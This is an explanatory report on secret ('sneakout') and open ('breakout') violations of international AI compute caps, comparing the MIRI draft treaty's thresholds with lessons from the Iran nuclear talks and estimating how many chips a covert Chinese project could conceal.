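# Sneakout and Breakout: Secret and Open Ways of Violating an AI Compute Cap

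## What is an AI compute cap, and what counts as breaking it secretly or openly?

An AI compute cap is an agreed limit on the computing power used for AI. It can apply to a single training run, a cluster of chips, or all the chips a country holds. Researchers have proposed such caps so that rival states, especially the United States and China, could slow or halt work on the most capable AI systems without having to trust each other. A state could break a cap secretly while claiming to comply, which analysts call sneakout, or it could openly leave or defy the agreement and race ahead, which they call breakout. Analysts developed this distinction during the nuclear talks with Iran.

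### Why the limit falls on chips

Companies build modern AI systems by training them. A computer processes a vast amount of text or other data and adjusts the system's internal numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, until its outputs improve. Nearly all of this work is multiplication and addition, so people usually measure a training run by its total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP (short for floating-point operations). DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in mid-2025, took about 3 trillion trillion (3 × 10^24) FLOP to train.

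Frontier developers use thousands of specialised chips because ordinary processors would be too slow. These chips are expensive physical objects made in a small number of factories, so Scher and Thiergart (2024) argued in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that inspectors should track them from the factory onwards and not rely on spotting secret data centres. Better algorithms also drive AI progress, but inspectors cannot track them as they can chips.

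Chips differ in speed, so analysts count them in a common unit, the H100-equivalent (H100e). An Nvidia H100 performs 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, and a chip twice as fast counts as two H100e. H100e measures how fast hardware can work, while FLOP measures how much work it has done. A small cluster that runs for long enough can therefore perform as many FLOP as a large one does in a day.

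This is why it matters where a treaty puts its limit. A cap on training runs targets the danger most directly, because more computation has tended to produce more capable models, but inspectors then have to know what the chips were doing. A cap on clusters limits how much hardware may be kept together outside monitoring, so inspectors have to find the machines. A cap on national stocks limits how many chips a country has at all. It is the bluntest and costliest version, since the same chips also run existing AI services. But it does the most to slow a state that has stopped cooperating, because making a hundred thousand chips takes much longer than renouncing a treaty.

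### The MIRI draft as an example

In November 2025, four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which includes the full text of a model treaty. They propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt progress towards AI far beyond human ability, possibly for decades. They would prefer to limit what a model can do, but they limit computation because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They call their numerical limits guesses that need further study.

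The draft bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Its authors set the limit slightly below what leading models took in mid-2025 because they expect models of that size to be safe with the algorithms of the time and want a margin for better algorithms. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP are allowed only under supervision. The developer must hand over its code, data and an estimate of the total FLOP, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve in writing. Anyone may train below 10^22 FLOP without permission, because models of that size had so far looked harmless and a hobbyist is unlikely to exceed that threshold by accident.

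A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP covers post-training, meaning further training of a finished model. This limit exists because, by mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP and released many of them for anyone to download. A treaty can't recall those copies, but it can forbid large improvements to them.

The cluster rule supports these limits. Any set of chips with more than 16 H100e of computing power must sit in a declared facility open to monitoring, and each party has 120 days to get its chips there. Chips count as one set if they share a location, exchange data faster than 25 gigabits a second or work on a task together, so three eight-chip H100 servers in one building are over the line. (A later revision also counts memory, to hinder training spread across many small clusters, a remedy that *The Closing Window* (2026) discusses too.)

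Why sixteen? The main reason is time. According to the draft, 16 H100s need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP, and the sum is easy to check. On 8-bit numbers, a coarser format, an H100 runs at about twice its 16-bit speed, or 1,979 trillion operations a second. The authors assume that training gets half of that out of the chip. Sixteen chips then manage

16 × 1.979 × 10^15 × 0.5 ≈ 1.58 × 10^16 operations a second.

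Dividing 10^22 by this figure gives about 632,000 seconds, or 7.3 days. The banned level of 10^24 takes a hundred times as long, or two years. The statement is correct under its assumptions, which its authors call realistic but optimistic. With 16-bit numbers, reaching 10^22 would take about two weeks instead of one.

The post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP is easier to evade. By the same arithmetic, sixteen H100s reach it in 73 days, so an owner could break it on hardware that nobody monitors. A declared data centre with 10,000 H100s would pass 10^24 FLOP in about 28 hours. Counting its chips does little to show whether it is complying, so inspectors have to watch what the chips do.

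The authors also chose this limit for practical reasons. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals own that many. A lower limit would be harder to enforce, and even this one is ambitious. The authors think sites with 10,000 chips are probably easy to find, are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect considerable difficulty finding sites with fewer than 100.

The draft agreement doesn't limit how many AI chips a country can hold, and existing chips may keep running existing models under monitoring. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a state that decided to violate the agreement could therefore move fast. If the world had scrapped its AI chips and their supply chain, rebuilding might take a decade or more. They accept this risk to preserve today's AI services, and they trust strong verification and the political will to enforce the agreement to stop a rogue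 state. But verification would reveal little more about a state that is racing openly, so stopping it would depend almost entirely on enforcement.

A fixed cap also becomes looser over time. Scher and colleagues report that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen about threefold a year. At that rate, the same cap would be 27 times looser after three years. Their draft therefore restricts AI research as well. It also lets the head of its technical body change the thresholds immediately in an emergency for thirty days, after which the United States and China must both agree. According to *The Closing Window*, a cap requires that dangerous models need large, monitored clusters and that models below the threshold stay harmless. If either condition fails, a dangerous model could appear without anyone having broken the cap.

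### Secret or open, inside or outside

Sneakout means breaking the cap secretly while staying in the agreement and claiming to comply. Breakout means breaking it openly, either after withdrawing from the agreement or in defiance of it, and racing ahead before others can respond. Each term covers both whether the state conceals what it is doing and whether the treaty still binds it, which are separate questions. Four cases show why it helps to consider them separately.

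| Case | Secret or open? | Still bound by the treaty? | What the state does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden chips | Secret | Yes | Trains on chips it never declared |
| Hidden use of declared chips | Secret | Yes | Shows inspectors the chips and lies about the work they do |
| Open defiance | Open | Yes | Exceeds the cap without withdrawing |
| Lawful exit, then a race | Open | No, once any notice period has ended | Withdraws under the treaty's own terms and trains without limit |

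Hidden chips and hidden use are both sneakout, and legally they are much the same offence, but they pose different problems for an inspector. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) distinguishes detecting hidden capacity from preventing escape from the control regime, that is, stopping violations at sites already under control. Detecting hidden capacity becomes intractable as the facility needed for a dangerous model shrinks. Control of known sites is less affected because it works chip by chip.

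When a party breaks the cap openly, the other parties know about the breach, have full legal grounds to object, and must decide how to respond. Scher and colleagues say that their methods for catching covert violations do not prevent overt ones. They rely instead on export controls, sanctions and, if these fail, action to disrupt the violating project.

A state can defeat the cap without violating it by withdrawing lawfully. Treaties of this kind usually let a party leave, and withdrawal clauses usually contain a notice period, as *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) points out. The MIRI draft has a withdrawal article of its own. Once the notice period ends, the state has no obligations under the cap and can train a model a hundred times over the old limit without breaking any rule. The cap has still failed, because the other parties held back their own developers in exchange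 for assurance that their rivals were doing the same, and the withdrawal removes that assurance. The departing state also keeps the chips, buildings and trained staff that it legally assembled as a member. Other states' defence ministries would therefore face most of what they had feared from a breach, even though the withdrawal is legal.

The remaining parties could respond to a withdrawal. The MIRI draft commits them to deny AI chips to states outside the agreement and to assist, or at least not impede, reasonable measures against superintelligence projects there. These promises among members give a state more to lose by leaving, but they don't make leaving illegal.

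The table omits one combination, a secret project in a country that never joined the treaty. That country breaks no promise, so the problem is the treaty's coverage, not compliance. One case can also follow another, since a state might hide chips while it is a member and announce its withdrawal only when the hidden work is well advanced.

Authors do not use "breakout" consistently. Scher and colleagues define it as an attempt to create superintelligence before anyone else can stop it, whether or not the attempt is secret. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of a pause between two rival powers, uses the word for an advance that the rival does not answer, and in that model the advance is secret. Its results on how much monitoring it takes to deter a breakout are therefore about sneakout. The nuclear literature has the same problem. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons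 Proliferation* (2025) models "opportunistic breakout", meaning that additional states choose to pursue a bomb covertly. Before applying a "breakout time" from one study to another, it is therefore important to check whether the study assumes that the state acts in secret.

### What exists in December 2026

No treaty that caps AI computing power is known to be in force, and even a looser agreement is still only a goal in the most recent official plans. On 30 November 2026 the British Prime Minister's Office, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), announced that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The four proposed guardrails cover human control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers and public benefit, but none sets a limit in FLOP or chips. *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026), from the London think tank Chatham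 House, says Britain needs the support of the United States and China.

Companies have gone further than governments in making pledges, but these pledges bind no state. LaCasse reported on 4 December, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the firms that signed the ten Dumfries House Principles on responsible development. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that developers agree on common capability limits and stay below them until they can better understand and monitor AI behaviour. Fauchet (2026), in *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises*, welcomes the idea but expects such limits to fail unless they become a global agreement, because voluntary limits reward whoever ignores them.

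Some government rules mention training size. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart pointed to the European Union's AI Act and a 2023 US executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The AI Act uses training size to help decide which models carry extra duties, but it does not forbid developers from training larger models.

The proposals are more ambitious, and not all of them cap size. In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) responded with ideas for domestic law. One would require companies to spend, for instance, at least 70% of their computing power on serving outside customers and 25% on safety research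 that they publish. Such a rule limits how companies use their chips rather than how many they have, so the obvious way to cheat would be to hide what declared chips are used for. Under the same group's Plan A, as Gan summarizes it, the United States and China would agree in 2029 to avoid a race and pause frontier development in 2035. Inspectors would count chips, and all training would be confined to audited clusters.

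The United States and China have not reached such a deal. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that Beijing will refuse any pact that leaves it permanently in second place, and that Washington should be ready to threaten trade restrictions to get a mutual one. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a 24 November paper by American, Chinese and European researchers, found that the available methods for verifying a deal vary in maturity, and that arrangements both countries could accept will take more research, testing and talks with public authorities and industry.

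## Where does the distinction come from, and what did the Iran nuclear talks show?

Between 2013 and 2015, six powers (the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China) negotiated with Iran over how much of its nuclear programme it could keep. They wanted to stop Iran from building a bomb, and analysts distinguished two ways it might try. In a breakout, Iran would race to make bomb material at plants already under inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog. In a sneak-out, it would build a plant that the inspectors didn't know about. Strategists had debated breakout for years, but in September 2014 Reuters reported that some thought sneak-out might be the bigger risk, and that the powers had adjusted their demands to prevent it.

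The nuclear terms depend mainly on where the work happens, so applying them to AI can cause confusion. If Iran had quietly misused an inspected plant, nuclear analysts would usually have called it an attempted breakout, but quiet misuse of declared chips under a compute cap counts as sneakout.

### How to calculate breakout time

Natural uranium contains only 0.7% U-235, the isotope that sustains the chain reaction in a bomb. Centrifuges raise that share by spinning uranium gas at high speed. Iran had a large stock of uranium enriched to 3.5%, about the level that power stations use, but a weapon needs more than 90%.

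Breakout time is the time a state would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Olli Heinonen, a former head of inspections at the IAEA, explained the calculation in early 2015 in the Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time*. One bomb's worth is about 27 kg of uranium. Making that much from natural uranium takes about 5,000 separative work units (SWU), the standard measure of enrichment effort. Iran was running about 9,000 centrifuges of its oldest type, the IR-1, and the latest version of that machine did about 1 SWU a year. The time needed was therefore

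5,000 ÷ (9,000 × 1) ≈ 0.56 years, or a little under seven months.

Iran could go faster by starting from its 3.5% uranium, because it had already done much of the enrichment work. Heinonen estimated how much difference this made.

| IR-1 centrifuges running | Starting from natural uranium | Starting from 3.5% uranium |
|---|---|---|
| 9,000 (in operation in early 2015) | 6 to 7 months | 3 months |
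| 18,000 (all those installed) | About 3 months | 4 to 6 weeks |
| 6,500 (the level reported from the talks) | About 9 months | 7 to 8 months, if Iran's stock fell to 500 kg |

These figures are rough. Iran's IR-1s had averaged between 0.75 and 1 SWU a year, and at the lower rate the seven months in the example become nearly nine. Experts also disagreed about similar cases. Heinonen estimated seven to eight months for 6,500 machines and 500 kg of enriched uranium, while the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, estimated a year for 6,000 machines and the same stock. A critical analysis from the Foreign Policy Research Institute, an American think tank, cites the one-year estimate but still calls the one-year target almost meaningless.

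One reason is that after producing a bomb's worth of uranium, Iran would still have had to turn the gas into metal, build a working device and fit it to a missile. The Arms Control Association's *Appendix D*, a guide to these calculations, puts the extra time at several months or longer, and in 2010 the head of the US Defense Intelligence Agency told the Senate it would take three or four years. A single bomb would also have been of little use, because testing it would have left Iran with nothing to deter an attack, and without a test nobody could be sure it worked. The Foreign Policy Research Institute therefore distinguishes nominal breakout time, the time needed to produce one bomb's worth of material, from effective breakout time, the time needed to produce enough to be reasonably sure of ending up with a usable weapon. Enough probably means material for at least two or three bombs.

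### Why a secret plant looked more likely

Gary Samore, who advised President Obama on weapons of mass destruction until January 2013, told the journalist Gareth Porter that breakout time can only be calculated for plants where the number and type of centrifuges are known. Common Dreams published the interview in May 2014. The calculation also assumed that Iran would expel the inspectors and in effect announce that it wanted a bomb, all for a single weapon. Samore called this "an implausible scenario" and thought Iran far more likely to try what he called a sneakout.

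James Acton, a physicist at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, took the argument further in *Who Cares about an Iranian Nuclear Breakout?* (2014). The IAEA had found that six countries had violated their nonproliferation commitments: Iran, Iraq, North Korea, Libya, Romania and Syria. All six had hidden work they were obliged to report, and none had openly seized material under inspection. Acton thought this was entirely rational, because inspectors would probably notice even a small amount of enriched uranium missing from a declared plant but would struggle to find a small secret plant. He wanted the United States to make concessions on centrifuge numbers in return for more transparency, such as permission to take environmental samples in any public place and to interview Iranian scientists without minders.

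Six cases are not many, and they include only states that the IAEA caught. If these states avoided cheating at declared sites because inspectors at the time watched those sites closely, the pattern might not hold under an agreement with weaker inspections.

Iran's record fits Acton's account well. It bought centrifuge technology in the 1980s and 1990s from the smuggling network of the Pakistani scientist A.Q. Khan and kept its experiments secret. When an exiled opposition group exposed the programme in August 2002, Iran was running one hidden facility in Tehran, the Kalaye Electric workshop, and building two more at Natanz. In 2006 it resumed tunnelling into a mountain at Fordow, near Qom, and later began preparing the site for centrifuges. It declared Fordow to the IAEA only in September 2009, when Western intelligence agencies had found the site and were about to reveal it. By 2015 Iran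 had enriched uranium at four facilities, three of which it had failed to declare as the rules required.

American intelligence agencies had reached a similar view years before the talks. Their joint estimate, the National Intelligence Council's *Iran* (2007), judged with moderate confidence that Iran would probably use covert facilities rather than its declared sites to make highly enriched uranium for a weapon. Moderate confidence meant that the information was credible and plausible but not good enough or well enough corroborated to justify higher confidence. According to the Arms Control Association, the agencies still thought a secret route more likely when the deal was reached.

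Jeffrey Lewis, a nonproliferation expert at the Middlebury Institute, applied the same reasoning after Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. "Stealth, not speed, is the most important factor here," he told *Analyst* (Salem, 2025). Nobody outside Iran knew how many centrifuges it had in storage or where its highly enriched uranium was, so any estimate of its breakout time relied on guesses.

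### Why breakout time remained the test

Defenders of the breakout measure replied that a secret programme would take much longer than an open one and would almost certainly be detected. The US Director of National Intelligence, James Clapper, testified to that effect in April 2013. Iran's history gives this some support. Other states learned of its hidden plants before it had made enough material for a bomb, and according to the 2007 estimate, the exposure and the pressure that followed were the main reasons Iran halted its weapons programme in 2003. But detection was slow. Iran had begun buying centrifuge technology more than a decade before 2002, and it worked on Fordow for about three years before admitting to it. Heinonen also lists programmes that were better hidden. The Soviet centrifuge programme went undetected for years despite a huge intelligence effort, and South Africa built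 nuclear weapons and dismantled its programme before the IAEA saw it.

Limits on declared plants also make a secret plant harder to run. Iran could have enriched uranium to 3.5% at a known site and taken it to a small hidden one for the final stage, which Heinonen treats as a form of sneak-out. With fewer declared centrifuges and less enriched uranium, Iran would have had less to take. The Foreign Policy Research Institute adds that a large legal programme gives cover for illicit purchases, and that more efficient centrifuges allow smaller plants that are harder to find. Acton's proposed trade therefore had a drawback, even if he was right that sneak-out was the greater danger.

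The other defence was political. Samore didn't believe in the breakout scenario, but he expected it to be "the test for any deal" because it gave people something to measure. He said the administration needed a one-year figure to sell the agreement to Congress and American allies. Secretary of State John Kerry had told the Senate in April 2014 that Iran was about two months from a bomb's worth of material. Kerry wanted more than a year but suggested he might settle for six to twelve months. Robert Einhorn, who had worked on the issue at the State Department, admitted that choosing the number would be a political judgement.

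A one-year breakout time was still useful if other states could use the time to respond. Heinonen split breakout time into detection time and action time, meaning the time left to bring Iran back into compliance. If Iran made no effort to hide a violation, inspectors would notice within about two weeks, and the IAEA's board would need another week or two to act. If Iran hid a violation at a declared plant, laboratory results would take at least two months, and a second round of samples would take another month. Heinonen thought this might leave only three or four months for action.

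The Foreign Policy Research Institute doubted that the extra months would help much. It argued that the United States or Israel would need only a few weeks to bomb the plants, and that a government that had already begun to race was unlikely to be talked out of it. It suggested that Iran might be more reluctant to start if it expected a quick attack rather than a year of negotiations. It also warned that Iran could cheat slowly, without any clear moment of violation, for example by pretending that a conversion plant had broken down and letting its enriched uranium pile up. Heinonen calls this creep-out and says it had already begun on a small scale, since Iran's stock had stayed above the level set by the November 2013 interim agreement.

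### How the 2015 deal dealt with each route

The final agreement, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), came on 14 July 2015. To slow a breakout, it cut Iran's installed centrifuges from about 19,000 to 6,104 IR-1s and allowed only 5,060 of those to enrich uranium for the first ten years. It also limited the stock of low-enriched uranium to 300 kg for fifteen years. The Arms Control Association puts the breakout time under these limits at more than a year. Heinonen's method gives nearly the same answer, since 5,060 machines producing 1 SWU a year each would take 11.9 months to produce 5,000 SWU. Using the permitted stock would shorten that somewhat, but at 0.75 SWU a year per machine it would take almost sixteen months.

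Centrifuge limits do nothing about an undeclared plant. As Acton (2015) explains in *Iran Ain't Gonna Sneak Out Under This Deal*, the deal relied on monitoring the supply chain to guard against sneak-out. Inspectors would track centrifuge parts and yellowcake, the uranium concentrate from which centrifuge feed is made, so that Iran could not easily divert either to a hidden plant. A new working group would oversee imports of anything with a nuclear use, so if foreign intelligence agencies spotted an undeclared purchase, the purchase itself would be evidence of a secret programme. Iran also agreed to the Additional Protocol, a stronger set of inspection rules that the IAEA developed after the discovery of Iraq's secret programme.

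Inspectors could ask to visit undeclared sites, including military ones, but Iran could delay them. Under the procedure described in the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Iran Deal Limits Inspectors’ Access to Suspicious Sites*, the IAEA had to tell Iran what it suspected and why, and Iran then had two weeks to explain. If inspectors were still not satisfied, a commission of the seven countries and the European Union had a week to find a solution that at least five of its eight members supported. Iran then had three days to carry it out, for a total of 24 days. If Iran still refused, a further dispute process could last 30 days, so the Center put the real delay at 54 days. But in Acton's view, Iran would be in breach on day 25, and other states could then move to restore sanctions.

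Acton thought the 24-day delay made no material difference for nuclear work, because uranium leaves traces that inspectors can detect years later. Iran had tried to scrub the Kalaye workshop, and Syria had tried to clean up the site of a reactor that Israel bombed in 2007, but the IAEA found nuclear material at both. The Center's strongest objection concerned other activities, such as research on bomb design, which needs no enrichment plant and may leave no radioactive residue, so a delay of several weeks could be enough to clear the building. The two arguments are compatible, because the delay does much more harm when inspectors are looking for work that leaves no trace than when they are looking for uranium.

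The Center also worried that intelligence services would withhold tips if the IAEA had to show Iran its reasons, and that inspectors would not risk a diplomatic crisis over a weak lead. Tips were essential because nobody could search every building in Iran. According to *How the Iran Deal Could Complicate U.S. Efforts* in *War on the Rocks*, any attempt at a bomb would probably rely on covert facilities, and inspectors would need accurate national intelligence to direct them to suspect sites. Acton accepted that small hidden plants might escape notice even under the deal, but argued that the IAEA would have had weaker powers to look for them without it.

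### From the American exit to late 2026

The JCPOA failed after the United States withdrew, not because anyone caught Iran cheating. President Trump left the deal in May 2018, even though it had no withdrawal clause. Acton (2026) recalls in *The Latest Iran Deal Ignores the Lessons of the Past* that three months earlier, Trump's own director of national intelligence had publicly assessed that Iran was complying.

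From 2019 Iran openly exceeded the limits one after another. It usually announced each step, and it presented them as a response to the American exit. In February 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol, and two months later it began enriching uranium to 60%, which is close to weapons grade. Inspectors could still measure much of the growing stock. By July 2024 the US Secretary of State, Antony Blinken, put Iran's breakout time at one or two weeks.

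At that speed, breakout starts to resemble sneakout. Heinonen had allowed up to two weeks to detect a violation that Iran made no attempt to hide. If a plant can produce a bomb's worth of uranium in less time than that, the material may exist before anyone detects the violation. *How Iran's Nuclear Breakout Easily Could Become a Sneakout*, from JINSA, a Washington security think tank, warned that this could happen if Iran installed enough advanced centrifuges.

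On 12 June 2025 Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but Israel began bombing that day, and the United States joined the attacks on 22 June. The attacks destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. *Iran's real fortification at Pickaxe Mountain is doubt* (Croucher, 2026) reports that estimates of the setback ranged from a few months, in a leaked intelligence assessment, to one to two years, from the Pentagon. Israel and the United States attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. A memorandum of 18 June was supposed to end that war, but the 60 days allowed for negotiating a final agreement ran out on 17 August, according to Xinhua's *Iran's decision on NPT withdrawal depends on U.S. behavior* (2026).

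The IAEA has not returned to the bombed sites since June 2025. In Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency admits it doesn't know exactly where the Isfahan plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. It also can't account for Iran's highly enriched uranium, which Croucher puts at more than 400 kg enriched to 60%. In the quarter before the IAEA board's November meeting, inspectors visited only the undamaged Bushehr power station, according to The Jerusalem Post's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*. The United States, Britain, France and Germany accuse Iran of stonewalling. Iran answers that the United States sits on the IAEA's board and could use whatever inspectors learned to choose targets for the next attack.

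Israel and the United States believe that after the 2025 strikes, Iran moved thousands of centrifuges to Pickaxe Mountain, a tunnel complex near Natanz. *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity* (Bermudez, 2026) found more building work at the site in 2026 than in any earlier year. But satellites can't show what is happening underground, and an attack would require proof of nuclear activity, according to *Why the US and Israel have not struck Iran's Pickaxe Mountain* (Ben-Yishai, 2026). In June, Acton put the chance of an Iranian bomb within three years at 50% (Bateman and Acton, 2026, *Iran Will Probably Still Get Nukes*).

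Iran remains a member of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which forbids it from building nuclear weapons. Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of its Supreme National Security Council, said in September that Iran had not decided whether to leave and that this would depend on Washington's behaviour. By late November members of parliament had drafted several withdrawal bills and were waiting for the authorities to decide, according to RIA Novosti's *Иран подготовил несколько законопроектов о выходе из ДНЯО, заявил депутат* (2026).

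### Which route did Iran take?

Iran has used parts of both routes but is not known to have completed either. It tried to sneak out before 2002 and again at Fordow. While the JCPOA was in force on both sides, American intelligence judged that Iran was complying. After the United States left, Iran openly defied the limits but did not race for a bomb, even when it could have made the uranium for one in a week or two. Since June 2025 it has kept its nuclear material and perhaps thousands of centrifuges out of inspectors' sight. This is not quite sneakout, because Iran openly refuses the inspections and everyone knows the uranium is missing.

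Samore and Acton were right, at least up to 2025, that Iran would not dash for a bomb at inspected plants. But they overlooked how useful those plants would be for a later secret effort. Iran made its 60% uranium at sites that the IAEA knew about, and the missing stock would now give any hidden plant a long head start. The breakout limits that Acton considered less important had kept that stock from accumulating. Limits on breakout can therefore also help guard against sneakout, because a state can later hide what it builds up in the open.

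The United States was able to leave the JCPOA without starting a nuclear race of its own, because the deal restricted Iran's nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. If an AI compute cap bound both the United States and China, whichever country left could itself start racing.

### What carries over to chips

An analyst can use the same basic calculation for chips as for centrifuges, dividing the work required by the number of machines and the speed of each. Supply-chain monitoring also carries over, because a hidden data centre needs chips just as a hidden enrichment plant needs centrifuges and uranium. Acton's point about precise wording applies too. A 2003 agreement under which Iran suspended enrichment collapsed within a year because the two sides disagreed about whether it also banned making centrifuge parts and preparing uranium gas. The JCPOA ran to 159 pages. A compute cap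 would need similar care in defining a training run or a cluster, or its parties could argue for months about whether anyone had broken it.

The amount of work required is much harder to estimate for AI. A bomb takes about 27 kg of weapons-grade uranium, and producing it will take the same 5,000 SWU in ten years as it does now. Nobody knows how many FLOP a dangerous model would take, and the number keeps falling. If it falls threefold each year, as Scher and colleagues report, chips that need twelve months to train such a model today would need four months a year from now, and the same chips would need about 40 days a year after that. Better centrifuges also shorten breakout time, but Iran had to build and install them where inspectors might notice, whereas a better algorithm requires no construction.

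Civilian use also makes chips harder to restrict. Heinonen thought Iran's nuclear infrastructure was much larger than it needed, so the JCPOA could remove two-thirds of its centrifuges without cutting off anyone's electricity. A similar cut in AI chips would disrupt services that people use every day. Inspectors can also tell from a dust sample how highly a plant has enriched its uranium, but a chip carries no such record of what it has computed. President Obama defended the 24-day procedure by saying that you can't put a nuclear facility on a dolly and wheel it away. Servers can be moved that way, so an access delay that was tolerable for uranium might be far too long for a suspected data centre.

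A model trained up to the legal limit is roughly like low-enriched uranium, because both contain work that a violator need not repeat. But Iran could give up its uranium by shipping it abroad, whereas a developer that hands over a model can keep a copy. There may also be less time to react once the forbidden work is finished. Iran would have needed months or years to turn its uranium into a usable weapon, while a developer can start running a finished model on the chips that trained it.

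## How much computing power could a violator use by each route?

A state that breaks a compute cap openly can use every chip it controls, including those inspectors have counted, but a secret violator can use only the chips it manages to hide. One detailed estimate puts a secret Chinese project at about 1.5 million H100e, less than 1% of the world's AI chips at the start of 2029, the year of the imagined deal. In the same scenario, China would begin an open race with about 16 million H100e and the United States with about 160 million. Other states might destroy or disable many of those chips, so what an open violator can do depends mostly on how fast those states respond.

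### How many chips could China hide?

The estimate is part of Plan A, the proposed US–China deal at the centre of *AI 2040*, by the non-profit research group AI Futures Project. Axios' *First look* (2026) broke the news of the plan's release on 9 July. Plan A is written as a story in which the 2029 deal delays superintelligence until 2040, but *AI 2040* presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction.

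A supplement on covert projects estimates how much computing power China could hold back if it began diverting chips a year before the deal. The median estimate is about 1.5 million H100e, and the 80% interval runs from 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI compute when the deal starts. The scenario has about 200 million H100e in the world at the start of 2029, so the median is about 0.75% of the total and the interval is 200,000 to 2.8 million H100e. In the branch where China actually runs a covert project, the scenario assumes a smaller one, with about 500,000 H100e.

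These numbers assume that China runs the diversion competently and that the United States does the same with Plan A's policies. They also cover only what China could take without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. A Chinese government could hide more if it were willing to leave suspicious traces or if it faced a distracted American administration. However, the 1.5 million figure doesn't account for the chance that the United States later finds the project and shuts it down.

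Inspectors can estimate the most chips a hidden project could have by subtracting the chips they can match to known sites from the total. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of Plan A's text, describes this method in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Sales records show where most AI chips went, because so few companies design and make them. Most of the chips are also in data centres that are hard to hide because they draw as much electricity as a power station produces. Alexander reports that the AI Futures Project expects to trace 98.5% of existing chips. The missing 1.5% is slightly above the top of the supplement's interval, so it is closer to a bad case than to a best guess.

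Alexander takes the 98.5% to mean that the United States could audit at least that share of China's chips, but the supplement's interval refers to the world's chips. The difference matters because inspectors could account for nearly every chip in the world and still miss a large share of China's. According to Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, a critique by the researcher Tom Davidson, the United States holds 80% of the world's AI compute before the deal in this scenario, China 8% and everyone else 12%. China's share of 200 million is 16 million. A hidden stock of 1.5 million would equal about 9% of that, and one of 2.8 million would equal more than a sixth.

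The AI Futures Project says its members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain quite uncertain. The estimate is a structured judgement, and the best outside check on it is the record of actual smuggling.

### What the smuggling record suggests

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but many have arrived anyway. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100e reaching China despite the restrictions through the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of China's total AI compute.

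Epoch added up the chips alleged in indictments and press investigations to have left legitimate supply chains, which came to nearly 300,000 H100e. It then lowered the total because some allegations might be false or exaggerated, and raised it to account for undetected cases. Its central guess was that investigators had detected a quarter of the trade, but it allowed for anything from 10% to 80%. This gave a median estimate of about 530,000 H100e.

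The second calculation started from the grey market inside China. Epoch multiplied the number of vendors, somewhere between 38 and 150 in 2024, by the number of chips each sold in a year, which could be a couple of hundred or 12,000. Adding an allowance for buyers who arranged their own imports brought the total to about 700,000. Epoch then blended the two calculations to produce its published estimate. They agree fairly well, but they are not independent because they share some cases. An earlier estimate from ChinaTalk put the total at 452,000 H100e, well within Epoch's interval.

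The record makes the AI Futures Project's absolute numbers look attainable, since Epoch's whole interval fits inside the project's range of 200,000 to 2.8 million. The two estimates agree less well as shares of the world's chips. Epoch's median was about 3% of the world's stock at the end of 2025, twice the top of the AI Futures Project's interval for that share.

Some of that difference arises because Epoch also counts chips whose disappearance became public. Subtracting all 300,000 alleged chips from Epoch's median leaves about 360,000 that escaped notice, or roughly 1.6% of the world's stock. If some of the alleged chips never reached China, the unnoticed share was larger. Epoch's figure also covers two years of smuggling, while Plan A allows China one year of preparation. Even so, a range that stops at 1.4% seems to depend on the United States policing chips considerably better than it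 has so far. If China could hide 3% of the scenario's 200 million H100e, it would have 6 million, four times the scenario's median estimate.

Smuggling figures are an imperfect guide to what a violator could do under a treaty. Export controls are American law and bind sellers, and China never agreed to them. Selling controlled chips is legal inside China, which is why reporters for the Wall Street Journal and the New York Times could each find 70 or more distributors in 2024, many of them advertising online. Once the chips are across the border, the buyer can install them in an ordinary data centre. Under a compute cap, China would have promised to declare them. A covert project would have to conceal its power supply, staff and replacement parts for as long as it ran, while foreign auditors watched the factories that make new chips.

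Late discovery is also more useful under a treaty than under export controls. Epoch notes that smuggling is easier to detect than to intercept, since catching a repeat offender reveals the earlier shipments. This does little for export controls, because by then the chips are already in use. Under a treaty, finding a hidden project in its second year is still worthwhile if the project needs longer than that to produce anything dangerous.

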